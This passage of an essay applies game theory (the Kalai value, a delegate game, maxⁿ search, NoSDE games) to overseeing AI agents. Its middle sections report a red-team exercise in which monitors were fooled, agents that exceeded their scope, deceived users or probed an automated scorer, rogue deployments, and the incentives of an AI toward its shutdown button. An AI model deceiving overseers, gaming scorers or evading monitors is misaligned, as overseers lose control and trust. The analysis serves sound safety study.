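Kalai and Kalai solve each part separately and add the results. In the common part, the players can choose the best outcome, which gives 3 each. In the zero-sum part, the overseer can guarantee itself 0 by restricting, and the agent can hold the overseer to 0 by diverting, so the minimax value is 0. The total, which they call the cooperative-competitive value, is (3,3). To reach it, the overseer delegates, the agent cooperates, and the overseer passes one of its four points to the agent. Each then has two points more than in equilibrium. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) notes that the calculation is fast even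 in large games because both parts are easy to solve.

The zero-sum part measures bargaining strength, and in the delegate game it favours neither player. Kalai and Kalai give an example in which it favours one. Two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, with demand for 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, with demand for 100. If they pick the same place, they split its customers. The first seller earns \$1 per hot dog and the second earns \$2. Their combined profit is highest when the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach, where they earn \$40 and \$200, an average of \$120. In the zero-sum part, both go to the beach and the first seller loses \$25 to the second. Subtracting that \$25 from the average gives the first seller a value of \$95, and adding it gives the second \$145, so the second has to pay the first \$55.

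Kalai and Kalai show that no other rule satisfies six conditions they consider reasonable for an arbitrator. For example, the players must get the largest total available, and taking an action or some information away from a player must never benefit that player. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula for any number of players that agrees with this value when there are two.

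The value is hard to apply to an AI agent because it assumes that the players can transfer payoffs one for one, as they can with money. Doubling the agent's payoffs in the delegate game changes none of its choices, but the formula then gives the overseer 3.5 instead of 3. The split therefore depends on a common unit, which the test for strict competition does not need. It is also unclear what an overseer could use to pay an AI agent, or at what exchange rate.

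The deal also needs enforcement. If the overseer gives the agent one point only when it cooperates, the agent gets 3 either way and has no reason to prefer cooperating. Kalai and Kalai allow for private information but assume that it becomes known after play, as the weather at the beach would. They explicitly exclude private tastes that nobody can ever check, and an AI agent's goals may be of this kind.

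### A small change in the agent's payoffs

Now suppose the agent slightly prefers cooperating when the overseer trusts it with the job. This changes only two of its payoffs, each by one point.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent diverts |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer delegates | 4, 3 | −2, 2 |
| Overseer restricts | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the overseer moves first and the agent can see its move, the overseer should now delegate. The agent then gets 3 from cooperating and 2 from diverting, so it cooperates and the overseer gets 4. If the overseer restricts, the agent diverts and the overseer gets 1. An overseer with a zero-sum model still restricts, because its own payoffs haven't changed and the model leaves out the agent's. It therefore gets three points less than it would by delegating.

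The overseer loses less by using a zero-sum model when interests are nearly opposed. Suppose that, after rescaling, the agent's payoff in every outcome is within $\varepsilon$ of the negative of the overseer's, and let $v$ be the overseer's security value. The agent has a strategy that holds the overseer to $v$ or less, which gives the agent at least $-v-\varepsilon$. An agent that responds well gets at least that much, so the overseer gets at most $v + 2\varepsilon$, whether in equilibrium or by moving first. Minimax play secures $v$, so the overseer loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by using the zero-sum model. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an overseer might reasonably accept that loss for the sake of simplicity. In the second delegate game, no rescaling brings $\varepsilon$ below 3, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

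*Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games* (2025) defines a class of games between zero-sum and general-sum ones and solves them as a sequence of zero-sum subproblems. This suggests that some classical methods can still work when payoffs are not quite zero-sum. Search trees in which every player has its own payoffs need a different procedure, which the next section describes.

### Equilibria, promises and threats

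If both sides of the second delegate game choose at the same time, it has three equilibria. In the first, the overseer delegates and the agent cooperates, which gives the overseer 4 and the agent 3. In the second, the overseer restricts and the agent diverts, and each gets 1. In the third, each side chooses by tossing a fair coin, which gives the overseer 1 and the agent 1.5 on average. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, but here the overseer gets 4 in the first and 1 in the other two.

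Like the two people choosing between the opera and the football, the overseer and the agent can each play their part of a different equilibrium. If the overseer delegates while the agent diverts, the overseer gets −2, its worst result. To delegate, it needs to be more than 50% confident that the agent will cooperate. The agent prefers to cooperate only if the overseer trusts it, so it may in turn be trying to guess whether the overseer does.

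Some guarantees of two-player zero-sum games can fail when there are more players, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, studies games in which each player plays separate two-player games against several others and the payoffs across all players sum to zero. Equilibria remain easy to compute, but different equilibria can give the same player different payoffs, and a player's equilibrium strategy may guarantee it less than another strategy would. An overseer facing several agents therefore cannot rely on the two-player guarantees just because the total payoff is fixed.

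Promises also matter when interests are only partly opposed. In the first delegate game, the agent would benefit from giving up its other options and binding itself to cooperate, because the overseer would then delegate and the agent would get 2 instead of 1. In a two-player zero-sum game, a promise like this is pointless because any gain for the overseer is a loss for the agent.

In the second delegate game, the agent might threaten to divert unless the overseer pays it. If the overseer moves first, this threat is no more credible than the established firm's threat of a price war, unless the agent can commit to it. The cooperative-competitive value assumes that each side can commit to its threats. In this game it is (3.5, 3.5), so the overseer gives the agent half a point for cooperation it could have had without a transfer.

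John Nash's theory of bargaining helps explain why this value contains a zero-sum game. If the players are sure to reach a deal that wastes nothing, a better threat can only give one player a larger share at the other's expense, so the choice of threats is zero-sum even though the bargain benefits both. A later section discusses how much an overseer gains from binding itself to a policy of audits and penalties.

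The security value is still guaranteed in all of these games. By restricting, the overseer gets at least 1, whatever the agent wants and whichever equilibrium it has in mind. To work out this guarantee, the overseer needs to know only its own payoffs and the actions available to each side. But an overseer who settles for it gives up the chance of getting 4 in the second game.

### Should overseers treat AI systems as worst-case opponents?

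The argument for modelling the interaction as zero-sum is that it gives the overseer's security value, the best payoff the overseer can guarantee whatever the AI system does. An overseer who plans for this worst case doesn't need to know the system's goals, which is useful because developers cannot reliably read those goals from its internal workings, and good behaviour during testing might not continue afterwards.

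METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, organises its risk assessments around the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. A worst-case model assumes the motive and examines only the means and opportunity. In a similar exercise in 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Assuming a motive let METR find weaknesses without waiting for a model with a motive to exploit them.

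However, worst-case planning loses value when the agent would have cooperated, as the second delegate game shows. Suppose the overseer doesn't know which of the two agents it faces, and believes with probability $r$ that it is the one that cooperates when trusted. Delegating is worth $4r - 2(1-r) = 6r - 2$, which beats restricting when $r$ exceeds one half. A worst-case overseer acts as if $r$ were zero, however much evidence it collects. But if a diverting agent made the overseer lose 200 points instead of 2, the overseer would need to be at least 98.5% confident before delegating. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in an AI system's goals, so when an action could do that much damage, the worst-case model and a careful estimate usually both favor restricting the agent.

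A more basic objection is that an overseer who needs to win against its own AI has already made a mistake. This is the non-adversarial principle, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher. *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, states it as a design rule that the operators and a sufficiently advanced AI should never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to defend it. Everything the AI computes follows from its designers' choices, so if it searches for ways around its designers, they chose to run that search, which Arbital compares to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

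The principle also exposes a weakness in the worst-case approach. A security value holds only against the actions in the model. If safety depends on an AI searching for an escape and finding none, the designers have to anticipate every route that a possibly superhuman search might cover. In the delegate game, restricting the agent is safe because the table includes no harm from a restricted agent, but a real agent may find a harmful move that the table omits.

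The two versions of the delegate game show the appeal of changing the agent instead. In the first version, no strategy secures the overseer a payoff of more than 1. Changing two of the agent's payoffs by one point each lets the overseer get 4.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to make such a change reliably, and Arbital calls the general problem open. An AI rewarded for having a shutdown button may want the button to exist but never to be pressed. If designers make it want the button pressed whenever the operators want that, it may try to influence what the operators want. If they make it want to shut down when someone presses the button, it may build another agent to finish the task. An AI that never thought about the button would avoid these problems, but a good model of the world would normally include the button. Each fix leaves the AI another way to pursue the same task.

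Arbital still recommends barriers, such as keeping an AI under development off the internet even if the designers trust it, just as engineers build a containment shell around a reactor that they do not expect to melt down. Worst-case analysis is a sensible way to design these barriers. The dispute is over whether to run a system when they might be all that prevents harm. Arbital says an escape attempt should astonish the designers and send them looking for the assumption that failed. An overseer who expects such attempts and plans to stop them has accepted a situation that the principle was meant to rule out.

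### What AI agents in recent incidents were trying to do

Incidents in 2026 give some evidence about agents' motives. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their permitted scope and used deception. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely acted this way to complete the task or to appear to have completed it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

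The largest incident, in July 2026, fits this pattern. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how an automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

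These motives seem only partly opposed to the overseer's. An agent that wants a high score and an overseer that wants good work agree when good work is the easiest way to score well, and conflict when cheating is easier. The agent resembles the one in the first delegate game, which diverts because it gains by doing so. Reducing the gain from cheating should therefore change its behaviour, whereas an agent that wanted the overseer to lose would look for another way to do damage.

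That is only partly reassuring, because the harm does not depend on the motive. The overseer in the delegate game gets −2 whether the agent diverts out of hostility or for a one-point gain. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), written by one of the Hugging Face investigators in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot.

The evidence also has gaps. An agent with long-term aims would have reason to hide them, so the lack of known cases does not prove that no such agents exist. METR found that agents were much weaker at tasks that required stealth or modeling an adversary, and that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, which monitors can read. Both findings make a well-hidden plan less likely for now. But METR's evidence came partly from AI companies that could redact information or withdraw from the assessment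 without public notice.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. These deployments would not have been highly robust against the companies' countermeasures, but METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

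## Searching a game tree in which every player has its own payoffs

In the second delegate game, an overseer who moves first can predict the agent's reply from the agent's own payoffs. A zero-sum search cannot do this because it stores only one number per outcome. Luckhardt and Irani turned this kind of prediction into a search method called maxⁿ in *An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games* (1986). The method works for any number of players and any payoffs.

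### The maxⁿ algorithm

The maxⁿ algorithm stores a list of payoffs at each leaf, one per player. At every other position, the player to move picks the option with the highest payoff for itself, and the program passes that option's full list up the tree. With two players and payoffs of $x$ and $-x$, this is ordinary minimax.

In Sturtevant and Bowling's three-player example, Player 1 chooses a, b or c, and Player 2 then chooses between two endings. Each ending has three payoffs, for Players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

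| Player 1's move | Endings open to Player 2 | Player 2's choice |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 3, 5) or (6, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 5) |
| b | (6, 4, 0) or (3, 5, 2) | (3, 5, 2) |
| c | (6, 4, 0) or (1, 4, 5) | tie |

Player 1 gets 1 after move a and 3 after move b. After move c, Player 2 chooses between two endings. Player 2 gets 4 in both, but Player 1 gets 6 in the first and 1 in the second. A program that breaks ties by taking the first ending assigns c a value of 6 and plays it. If Player 2 picks the second ending, Player 1 gets 1 instead of the 3 available from b.

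If maxⁿ searches to the end of the game, it is a form of backward induction, and Luckhardt and Irani proved that it finds an equilibrium. Every way of breaking ties leads to an equilibrium, so they said the choice doesn't matter, but it can change the players' payoffs. Here, one equilibrium gives Player 1 a payoff of 6 and the other gives it 3, and Player 2 decides which. Ties are harmless in a two-player zero-sum game because outcomes that are equally good for one player are equally good for the other.

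### How much of alpha-beta pruning survives

Alpha-beta pruning fails if the players' payoffs are unrelated, because any ending the program skips could be the best one for the player whose turn it is. Korf (1991), in *Multi-player alpha-beta pruning*, recovered some pruning by assuming that no payoff is below zero and that the payoffs in any position add up to at most a fixed total.

Suppose the players' payoffs total 9 and the program has already found a move worth 3 to Player 1. It examines another move and finds that Player 2 can answer it with an ending worth 7 to Player 2. That leaves at most 2 for Player 1, so the program can skip Player 2's other replies. This is called shallow pruning because it compares bounds from two consecutive moves.

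Deep pruning compares bounds from moves further apart in the tree, and Korf shows that it fails with three players. Suppose the total is again 9 and Player 1 has a move worth 5. After Player 1's other move, Player 2 can choose the ending (6, 1, 2) or let Player 3 choose between two more endings. The program finds that one of these is (2, 2, 5), so Player 3 can get at least 5 there and Player 1 at most 4. Since Player 1 can already get 5 from the first move, the last ending looks irrelevant.

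But the last ending can still change Player 2's choice. If it is (2, 3, 4), Player 3 prefers (2, 2, 5), so Player 2 lets Player 3 choose, and Player 1 should stay with the move worth 5. If it is (3, 0, 6), Player 3 would take it and leave Player 2 with nothing, so Player 2 chooses (6, 1, 2) and Player 1 gets 6. In a two-player game with opposed interests, Player 2's switch could not have helped Player 1.

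Korf proved that a search that examines positions in a fixed order and never returns to a skipped one can do no better than shallow pruning. With ideal move ordering, that is still a large saving. It reduces the effective number of moves per position from $b$ to

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{4b-3}}{2},$$

or about 5.9 when $b$ is 30, compared with 5.5 for alpha-beta with two players. In the average case, however, Korf found that the saving disappears as the tree gets deeper. This result assumes random, independent payoffs and depends on a conjecture that he supported only with experiments.

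Real games vary more than this model suggests. *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant and Korf, 2000) reports that shallow pruning reduced the number of positions examined in the card game Sergeant Major by a factor of about 100. Shallow pruning never applies in Hearts, according to *Lecture 9* (Sturtevant, 2013), because two players' scores reach the required total only if both already have the maximum. Methods that combine the bounds of all the players can do better. *Last-Branch and Speculative Pruning Algorithms for Maxn* (Sturtevant, 2003) reports that they reduced a six-move search in Chinese Checkers from 1.2 million positions to 100,000. One of these methods skips branches on a guess and returns to them if the guess is wrong.

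### Paranoid search and best-reply search

Another way to regain pruning is paranoid search, which assumes that all the opponents work together to minimise the searching player's payoff. This assumption turns the game into a two-player zero-sum one, so full alpha-beta pruning applies. In the three-player tree above, moves a and c are each worth 1 under this assumption and b is worth 3, so Player 1 plays b. If the search reaches the end of the game, 3 is Player 1's security value, the payoff it can guarantee whatever the opponents do.

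The paranoid assumption is often unrealistic, because real opponents rarely coordinate perfectly or sacrifice their own payoffs just to hurt someone else. It also does more harm as the search gets deeper. Schadd and Winands, in *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games*, cite a result about Rolit, a multi-player version of Othello. In a three-player game on a small board, a coalition can keep either of the first two players from scoring at all and hold the third to one point. A paranoid program that could search that far might consider all its moves equally hopeless, even if its opponents were not cooperating.

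Schadd and Winands proposed best-reply search as a compromise. After each move by the searching player, only the opponent with the most damaging reply moves, and the others pass. If Player 2 could hold the searching player to 3 and Player 3 could hold it to 2, the move is worth 2. Skipping the other replies lets the program look ahead through more of its own turns. With four players, 30 moves per position and two full rounds of play, maxⁿ without pruning examines about 656 billion positions. With ideal move ordering, paranoid search examines roughly 729 million and best-reply search about 8,000.

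However, many games do not allow passing, so best-reply search may evaluate positions that could never occur. It is unsuitable for card games such as Hearts and Spades, in which everyone must play a card to each trick. It also gives the searching player as many turns as all its opponents combined, and it can overlook an opponent's move that would help the searching player. In Chinese Checkers, it still won 72–88% of games against maxⁿ and 57–76% against paranoid search, depending on the number of players and the time allowed. In Rolit, with five seconds per move for both, it was only about as strong as paranoid search.

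Esser, Gras and colleagues, in *Improving Best-Reply Search*, addressed the illegal positions by having the other opponents make the move that a simple ranking rule puts first, instead of passing. Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Opponent-Pruning Paranoid Search*, generalised this by letting the programmer set how many opponents choose freely and how many moves each of them may consider. Their program won 53–77% of its Chinese Checkers games against Esser and colleagues' version, and its average advantage grew with the number of players. But they tuned their program separately for each number of players and time limit, and their method includes the older one as a special case, so some advantage was to be expected.

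Baier and Kaisers also found that searching one move deeper often made little difference. With four players, going from two moves to three, or from three to four, had almost no effect on Esser and colleagues' version. But it won 89.3% of games when it looked five moves ahead and its opponents looked four, because the fifth move is the searching player's own next turn. A five-move search also beat a six-move search in 59.9% of games.

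The results look very different in Monte Carlo tree search. In *An Overview of Search Techniques in Multi-Player Games*, Nijssen and Winands compared all three assumptions in both kinds of search. The table gives win rates in three-player Chinese Checkers with five seconds per move.

| Assumption about opponents | Depth-limited search | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own payoff (maxⁿ) | 0.0% | 54.2% |
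| All cooperate against the searcher (paranoid) | 25.9% | 19.0% |
| Only the most damaging opponent replies (best-reply) | 74.1% | 26.8% |

Monte Carlo tree search does not use alpha-beta pruning, so the paranoid and best-reply assumptions lose their main advantage. This suggests that maxⁿ did badly in the earlier tests largely because it could not search deeply enough, and that its assumption about opponents was fairly realistic.

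Learned networks could also help, but a network like AlphaZero's would have to estimate a payoff for each player instead of a single value. Baier and Kaisers used a hand-written evaluation function and left learned ones to future work. Schadd and Winands came closer to a learned function in Rolit, using average scores for board patterns from almost 100,000 games of Othello. To apply these two-player data, they treated all the opponents' pieces as one colour, so their evaluation function did not distinguish between opponents even when the search did.

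Players may also change their aims during a game. If only the winner gets anything, players who are behind have a reason to attack the leader, even if this weakens their own position. *Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games*, by Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus, therefore describes a program that changes strategy during play. It uses paranoid search when it is well ahead, attacks the leader when someone else is well ahead, and uses maxⁿ otherwise. Against three maxⁿ players in Hearts, it won 32% of tournaments, compared with 23% for a fourth maxⁿ player in the same seat. A version that attacked leaders but never switched to paranoid search won only 16%, because its attacks lost it points and helped the other two players.

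### When the program is wrong about what its opponents want

In a two-player zero-sum game, being wrong about the opponent's aims does little harm, because the minimax guarantee holds however the opponent plays. Maxⁿ has no such guarantee, because a move may be good only if the other players reply as predicted.

Sturtevant and Bowling show this with the card game Spades. Before each hand, players bid how many tricks they expect to take. They score 10 points per trick bid if they take at least that many, and lose the same amount if they fall short. Each extra trick, or overtrick, earns one point, but players lose 100 points for every ten overtricks. Suppose Players 1 and 2 have each bid one trick. Each pair in the table gives the number of tricks they take.

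| Player 1's move | Possible results | If Player 2 wants the most tricks | If Player 2 avoids overtricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 2) or (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| b | (1, 1) or (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| c | (1, 2) or (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

If Player 1 thinks Player 2 wants the most tricks, a and c look equally good. But if Player 2 is really avoiding overtricks, Player 1 misses its bid after a. Only c is safe in both cases, and maxⁿ with a single model of Player 2 gives no reason to prefer it.

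Sturtevant and Bowling measured the effect by having programs play three-player Spades with seven cards each, all face up. The programs searched every hand to the end, so evaluation errors could not affect the results. Some programs tried to avoid overtricks, and others tried to take as many tricks as possible. Each pairing played 100 sets of deals in six seating arrangements, for a total of 600 games, so equally strong types would each win half.

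Avoiding overtricks is the better strategy, and it won 74.7% of games when both types of player were right about their rivals' aims. Its win rate fell to 59.0% when the trick-maximisers wrongly assumed that their rivals were also maximising tricks, and below half, to 44.0%, when both types assumed that everyone shared their own aims.

The overtrick-avoiders' win rate dropped to 59.0% because they wrongly expected their rivals to understand them and chose their moves accordingly, even though they were still right about what those rivals wanted. Being wrong about an opponent's beliefs can therefore hurt a player too. The overtrick-avoiders did even worse, winning 53.5%, when they alone were wrong about what their rivals wanted.

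### Allowing for several possible opponents

Sturtevant and Bowling's solution, soft-maxⁿ, keeps a set of possible outcomes at each position instead of a single one. The program drops a move only if it is strictly dominated, meaning that some other move's worst outcome is better for the player whose turn it is than this move's best. It passes the outcomes of all the remaining moves up the tree. Sturtevant and Bowling proved that these sets contain the payoffs of every equilibrium without randomisation, though they may also contain others.

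In the three-player tree from the start of this section, c now gives Player 1 either 6 or 1, while b gives 3. The program still needs a rule for choosing between b and c. With a cautious rule it picks b, but with the rule that Sturtevant and Bowling used it picks c, because the average of 6 and 1 is 3.5. They acknowledge that there is no reason to think all the outcomes in a set are equally likely.

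Soft-maxⁿ can also work with vague models of the opponent. A program with several candidate models can keep only the preferences they share. In Spades, this meant assuming that opponents would rather make their bid than miss it, with no assumption about overtricks. However, the sets can become very large, and they do not include how likely each outcome is.

In *Prob-Maxn*, Sturtevant, Zinkevich and Bowling (2006) dealt with this by giving each candidate model a probability. They assumed that a player usually makes the best move according to its model but chooses at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Their program uses these probabilities to calculate expected payoffs.

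In one of their examples, a player chooses between three endings worth 31, 30 and 31 points to it, where each 31 includes an overtrick. Another player gets 10, −10 and −10. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a trick-maximiser chooses the three endings with probabilities 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, and an overtrick-avoider with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If both models are equally likely, the averages are 0.275, 0.45 and 0.275. The other player can therefore expect

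$$0.275 \times 10 - 0.45 \times 10 - 0.275 \times 10 = -4.5.$$

The next table combines the results of both papers. It gives the win rate of an overtrick-avoiding program against four types of maxⁿ player. The 50% entries are for a program playing against its own type.

| Opponent's aim, and what it thinks others want | maxⁿ, wrong model | soft-maxⁿ | prob-maxⁿ | maxⁿ, right model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
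| Most tricks; thinks others avoid overtricks | 53.5% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Most tricks; thinks others want most tricks | 44.0% | 53.5% | 59.8% | 59.0% |
| Avoids overtricks; thinks others want most tricks | 50% | 54.8% | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| Avoids overtricks; thinks others do too | 37.2% | 46.0% | 53.0% | 50% |

A vague model beat a wrong one in every case, by 5 to 15 percentage points. Prob-maxⁿ did better still, although its advantage over soft-maxⁿ in the first row was not statistically significant. In the last row, it beat a player that modelled its aims correctly. Sturtevant and colleagues think this is because allowing for error also protects it against mistakes about what its opponent believes.

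They also had the program update its probabilities from its opponents' play. By the end of a match, the probabilities had shifted towards the right type for 98.8% of the trick-maximisers and for 67% to 82% of the overtrick-avoiders, depending on what those players believed about others. Updating did not significantly improve the program's win rate, perhaps because it was already playing well against these opponents.

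An overseer can use the same methods. In the previous section, the overseer assigned probability $r$ to the agent being the type that cooperates when trusted, and valued delegating at $6r - 2$. This calculation is prob-maxⁿ with two models and no random moves. Under soft-maxⁿ, delegating has possible payoffs of 4 and −2. Their average is 1, the same as the payoff from restricting, so the averaging rule would not favor either choice.

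Knowing which models to include is harder. In Spades, the scoring rules suggest a short list of plausible aims, but an AI agent may have an aim its overseer never thought of. The random moves in prob-maxⁿ offer only limited protection against this. They represent unexpected behaviour as an occasional mistake, but an agent with an unlisted aim would keep pursuing it.

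## Judging unfinished positions when interests only partly diverge

When interests only partly diverge, an evaluation function has to return at least one number per player, as in maxⁿ, because one player's payoffs are no longer enough to predict what the others will do. Even one number per player is not enough when a player is indifferent between moves. In the three-player tree of the previous section, Player 2 was indifferent after move c between two endings, worth 6 and 1 to Player 1, and a single list of payoffs can represent only one of them.

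Ties are routine once players randomise, because in equilibrium a player randomises only between actions that are equally good for it. The problem therefore matters even when payoffs are finely graded, which should otherwise make exact ties rare.

### A two-state game with no deterministic equilibrium

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) describes a small two-state game that shows how serious the problem is. Only Player 1 chooses in state 1, and only Player 2 chooses in state 2. Whoever is choosing can keep the game in the current state or send it to the other one. Both players see everything, and the game has no element of chance.

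| State and action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

The game never ends, and rewards at each step count 0.75 times as much as those at the step before. A reward of 1 in every step is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4.

A stationary policy uses the same probabilities every time the game returns to a state. There are four combinations of stationary policies without randomising, and in each of them one player can gain by changing its policy. The next table gives that player's total payoff, starting from the state it controls.

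| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who wants to change | Payoff now | Payoff after changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps | keeps | Player 1 | 4 | 9 |
| sends | keeps | Player 2 | 4 | 5.14 |
| sends | sends | Player 1 | 0 | 4 |
| keeps | sends | Player 2 | 0 | 4 |

Each change leads to the next row, and the last row leads back to the first, so the game has no deterministic stationary equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE games (pronounced "nasty") and prove that each has exactly one stationary equilibrium, which requires randomising. The need to randomise is surprising because neither player has anything to hide.

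In this equilibrium, Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and Player 2 with probability 5/12. Keeping is worth 4 to Player 1, who will randomise only if sending is also worth 4. This requires state 2 to be worth 16/3 to Player 1, because 0.75 × 16/3 = 4. From state 2, Player 1 expects 3 + 0.75 × 16/3 = 7 if Player 2 keeps and 0.75 × 4 = 3 if Player 2 sends. If Player 2 sends with probability $q$, state 2 is worth $7 - 4q$ to Player 1, which equals 16/3 when $q$ is 5/12. The same calculation for Player 2 gives Player 1's probability of 2/3.

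Each player's probability makes the *other* player indifferent. Player 2's own payoffs give it no reason to prefer 5/12 to any other probability.

### Two games with the same action values

Many learning programs store action values, also called Q-values. An action value is the total payoff a player can expect if someone takes a given action now and everyone follows their policy afterwards. A chess program that knew every action value exactly could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest value. *Multiagent Learning in Games* (Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues, 2005) lists the action values of the two-state game. In state 2, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to Player 2, so Player 2 cannot tell from the action values how often to send.

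Zinkevich and colleagues prove that action values alone cannot determine the equilibrium of a NoSDE game, because for every such game there is another with exactly the same action values and a different equilibrium. One can build such a pair by raising Player 1's reward from 0 to 1 for sending and from 3 to 4 whenever Player 2 keeps.

| | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's action values in state 1 (keep, send) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
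| Player 1's action values in state 2 (keep, send) | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Player 2's action values in state 1 (keep, send) | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Player 2's action values in state 2 (keep, send) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Probability that Player 1 sends | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability that Player 2 sends | 5/12 | 3/4 |
| Value of state 2 to Player 1 | 5.33 | 4 |

A program given only the first four rows cannot determine which game it is playing, even with a perfect estimate for every player and action. If Player 2 mistakenly sent with probability 5/12 in the changed game, Player 1 would do better by always sending.

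The last row contains the missing information. In either game, a program that knows the value of state 2 to Player 1 can set that value equal to $7 - 4q$ and solve for $q$, Player 2's probability. Zinkevich and colleagues mention that storing state values alongside action values might avoid the problem, but they knew of no algorithm that did so.

This tie, like those in maxⁿ, would be harmless in a common-payoff game or a two-player zero-sum game with alternating moves. One player's tie can matter to the other only when their interests partly diverge.

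### Cyclic equilibria

Value iteration is a standard way to compute state values. It starts with a guess for each state, computes action values from those guesses, chooses an equilibrium for those action values, and uses it to compute new state values. In single-agent problems and two-player zero-sum games, repeating these steps makes the values converge to the correct ones. But in the two-state game, value iteration starting from all zeros never converges to the values of the stationary equilibrium, whichever rule the program uses to choose among equilibria.

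If value iteration starts from zero, the chosen actions soon repeat every five rounds. The calculation works backwards in time, so reversing the order of the rounds gives a schedule the players could follow.

| Stage | Player 1, if the game is in state 1 | Player 2, if the game is in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | keep |
| 2 | keep | keep |
| 3 | keep | send |
| 4 | send | send |
| 5 | send | keep |

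After stage 5, the schedule starts again. Neither player can gain by departing from it at any stage, so Zinkevich and colleagues call it a cyclic equilibrium. Play soon settles into a routine in which Player 1 sends the game to state 2 at stage 4, and Player 2 keeps it there for three stages before sending it back. A player about to choose expects more from this cycle than the 4 expected in the stationary equilibrium. At every stage, Player 1 expects at least 5.19 from state 1, and Player 2 expects at least 4.28 from state 2.

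The schedule contains no threats, because the cycle continues whatever anyone does. In tit-for-tat, by contrast, players punish defection by copying the other side's last move. But players following the schedule need to agree on the current stage, and Zinkevich and colleagues imagine a referee with a clock.

They also tested value iteration on random games with a discount of 0.75 and whole-number rewards from 0 to 99. The first set had 1,000 turn-taking games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. Nearly half of the games where value iteration failed to settle on a stationary policy had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. The rest had one, but value iteration did not find it. Value iteration reached a cycle of 100 stages or fewer in 99.99% of games.

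In the second set, players moved simultaneously. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions, none of the eight versions of value iteration found a stationary equilibrium. One version, which selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. The results show that the two-state game isn't an isolated case, although games with random rewards may not resemble any real interaction.

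Programs can still learn the stationary equilibrium if they keep more than the final action values. In *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2019) gave each state its own no-regret learner, an algorithm whose average payoff eventually comes close to that of the best single action in hindsight. These learners base their policies on the whole history of action values. The researchers tested six types in the two-state game, and the average action values approached the equilibrium values for all six. Only two types also learned to send with the correct probability of 2/3, while the others settled on different probabilities.

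Kash and colleagues had no proof that the two successful types would always work. One type gives extra weight to the most recent payoffs. Existing theory recommends counting these payoffs twice, but the type's current policy did not settle at that weight. It did settle when they were counted four times or more. Each player could also see the other's current policy during training, which real opponents may not allow. For anyone who evaluates a trained agent, the failures of the other four types may be more informative, because their value estimates looked fully converged even though their policies were wrong.

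### The enforceable payoff frontier

Another way to deal with ties is to store all the outcomes that a player could bring about, instead of predicting one. This is easiest in a commitment (Stackelberg) model, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (Ling, Kolter and Fang, 2022) gives a small example. The follower can exit, which gives both players 0, or stay. If it stays, the leader chooses between two endings. One gives the leader 10 and the follower −1, and the other gives the leader −1 and the follower 1.

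Without commitment, the leader would take the payoff of 10. The follower expects this and exits, so the leader gets 0. Maxⁿ gives the same result because it assigns the payoffs (10, −1) to the position where the leader moves.

Now suppose the leader can commit to choosing between the two endings with a fair coin. The follower expects (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 from staying and is indifferent. If it stays, the leader gets (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5. The usual definition assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, but the leader can do almost as well without this assumption. If the leader gives the follower its better ending 51% of the time, the follower strictly prefers to stay and the leader still gets 4.39.

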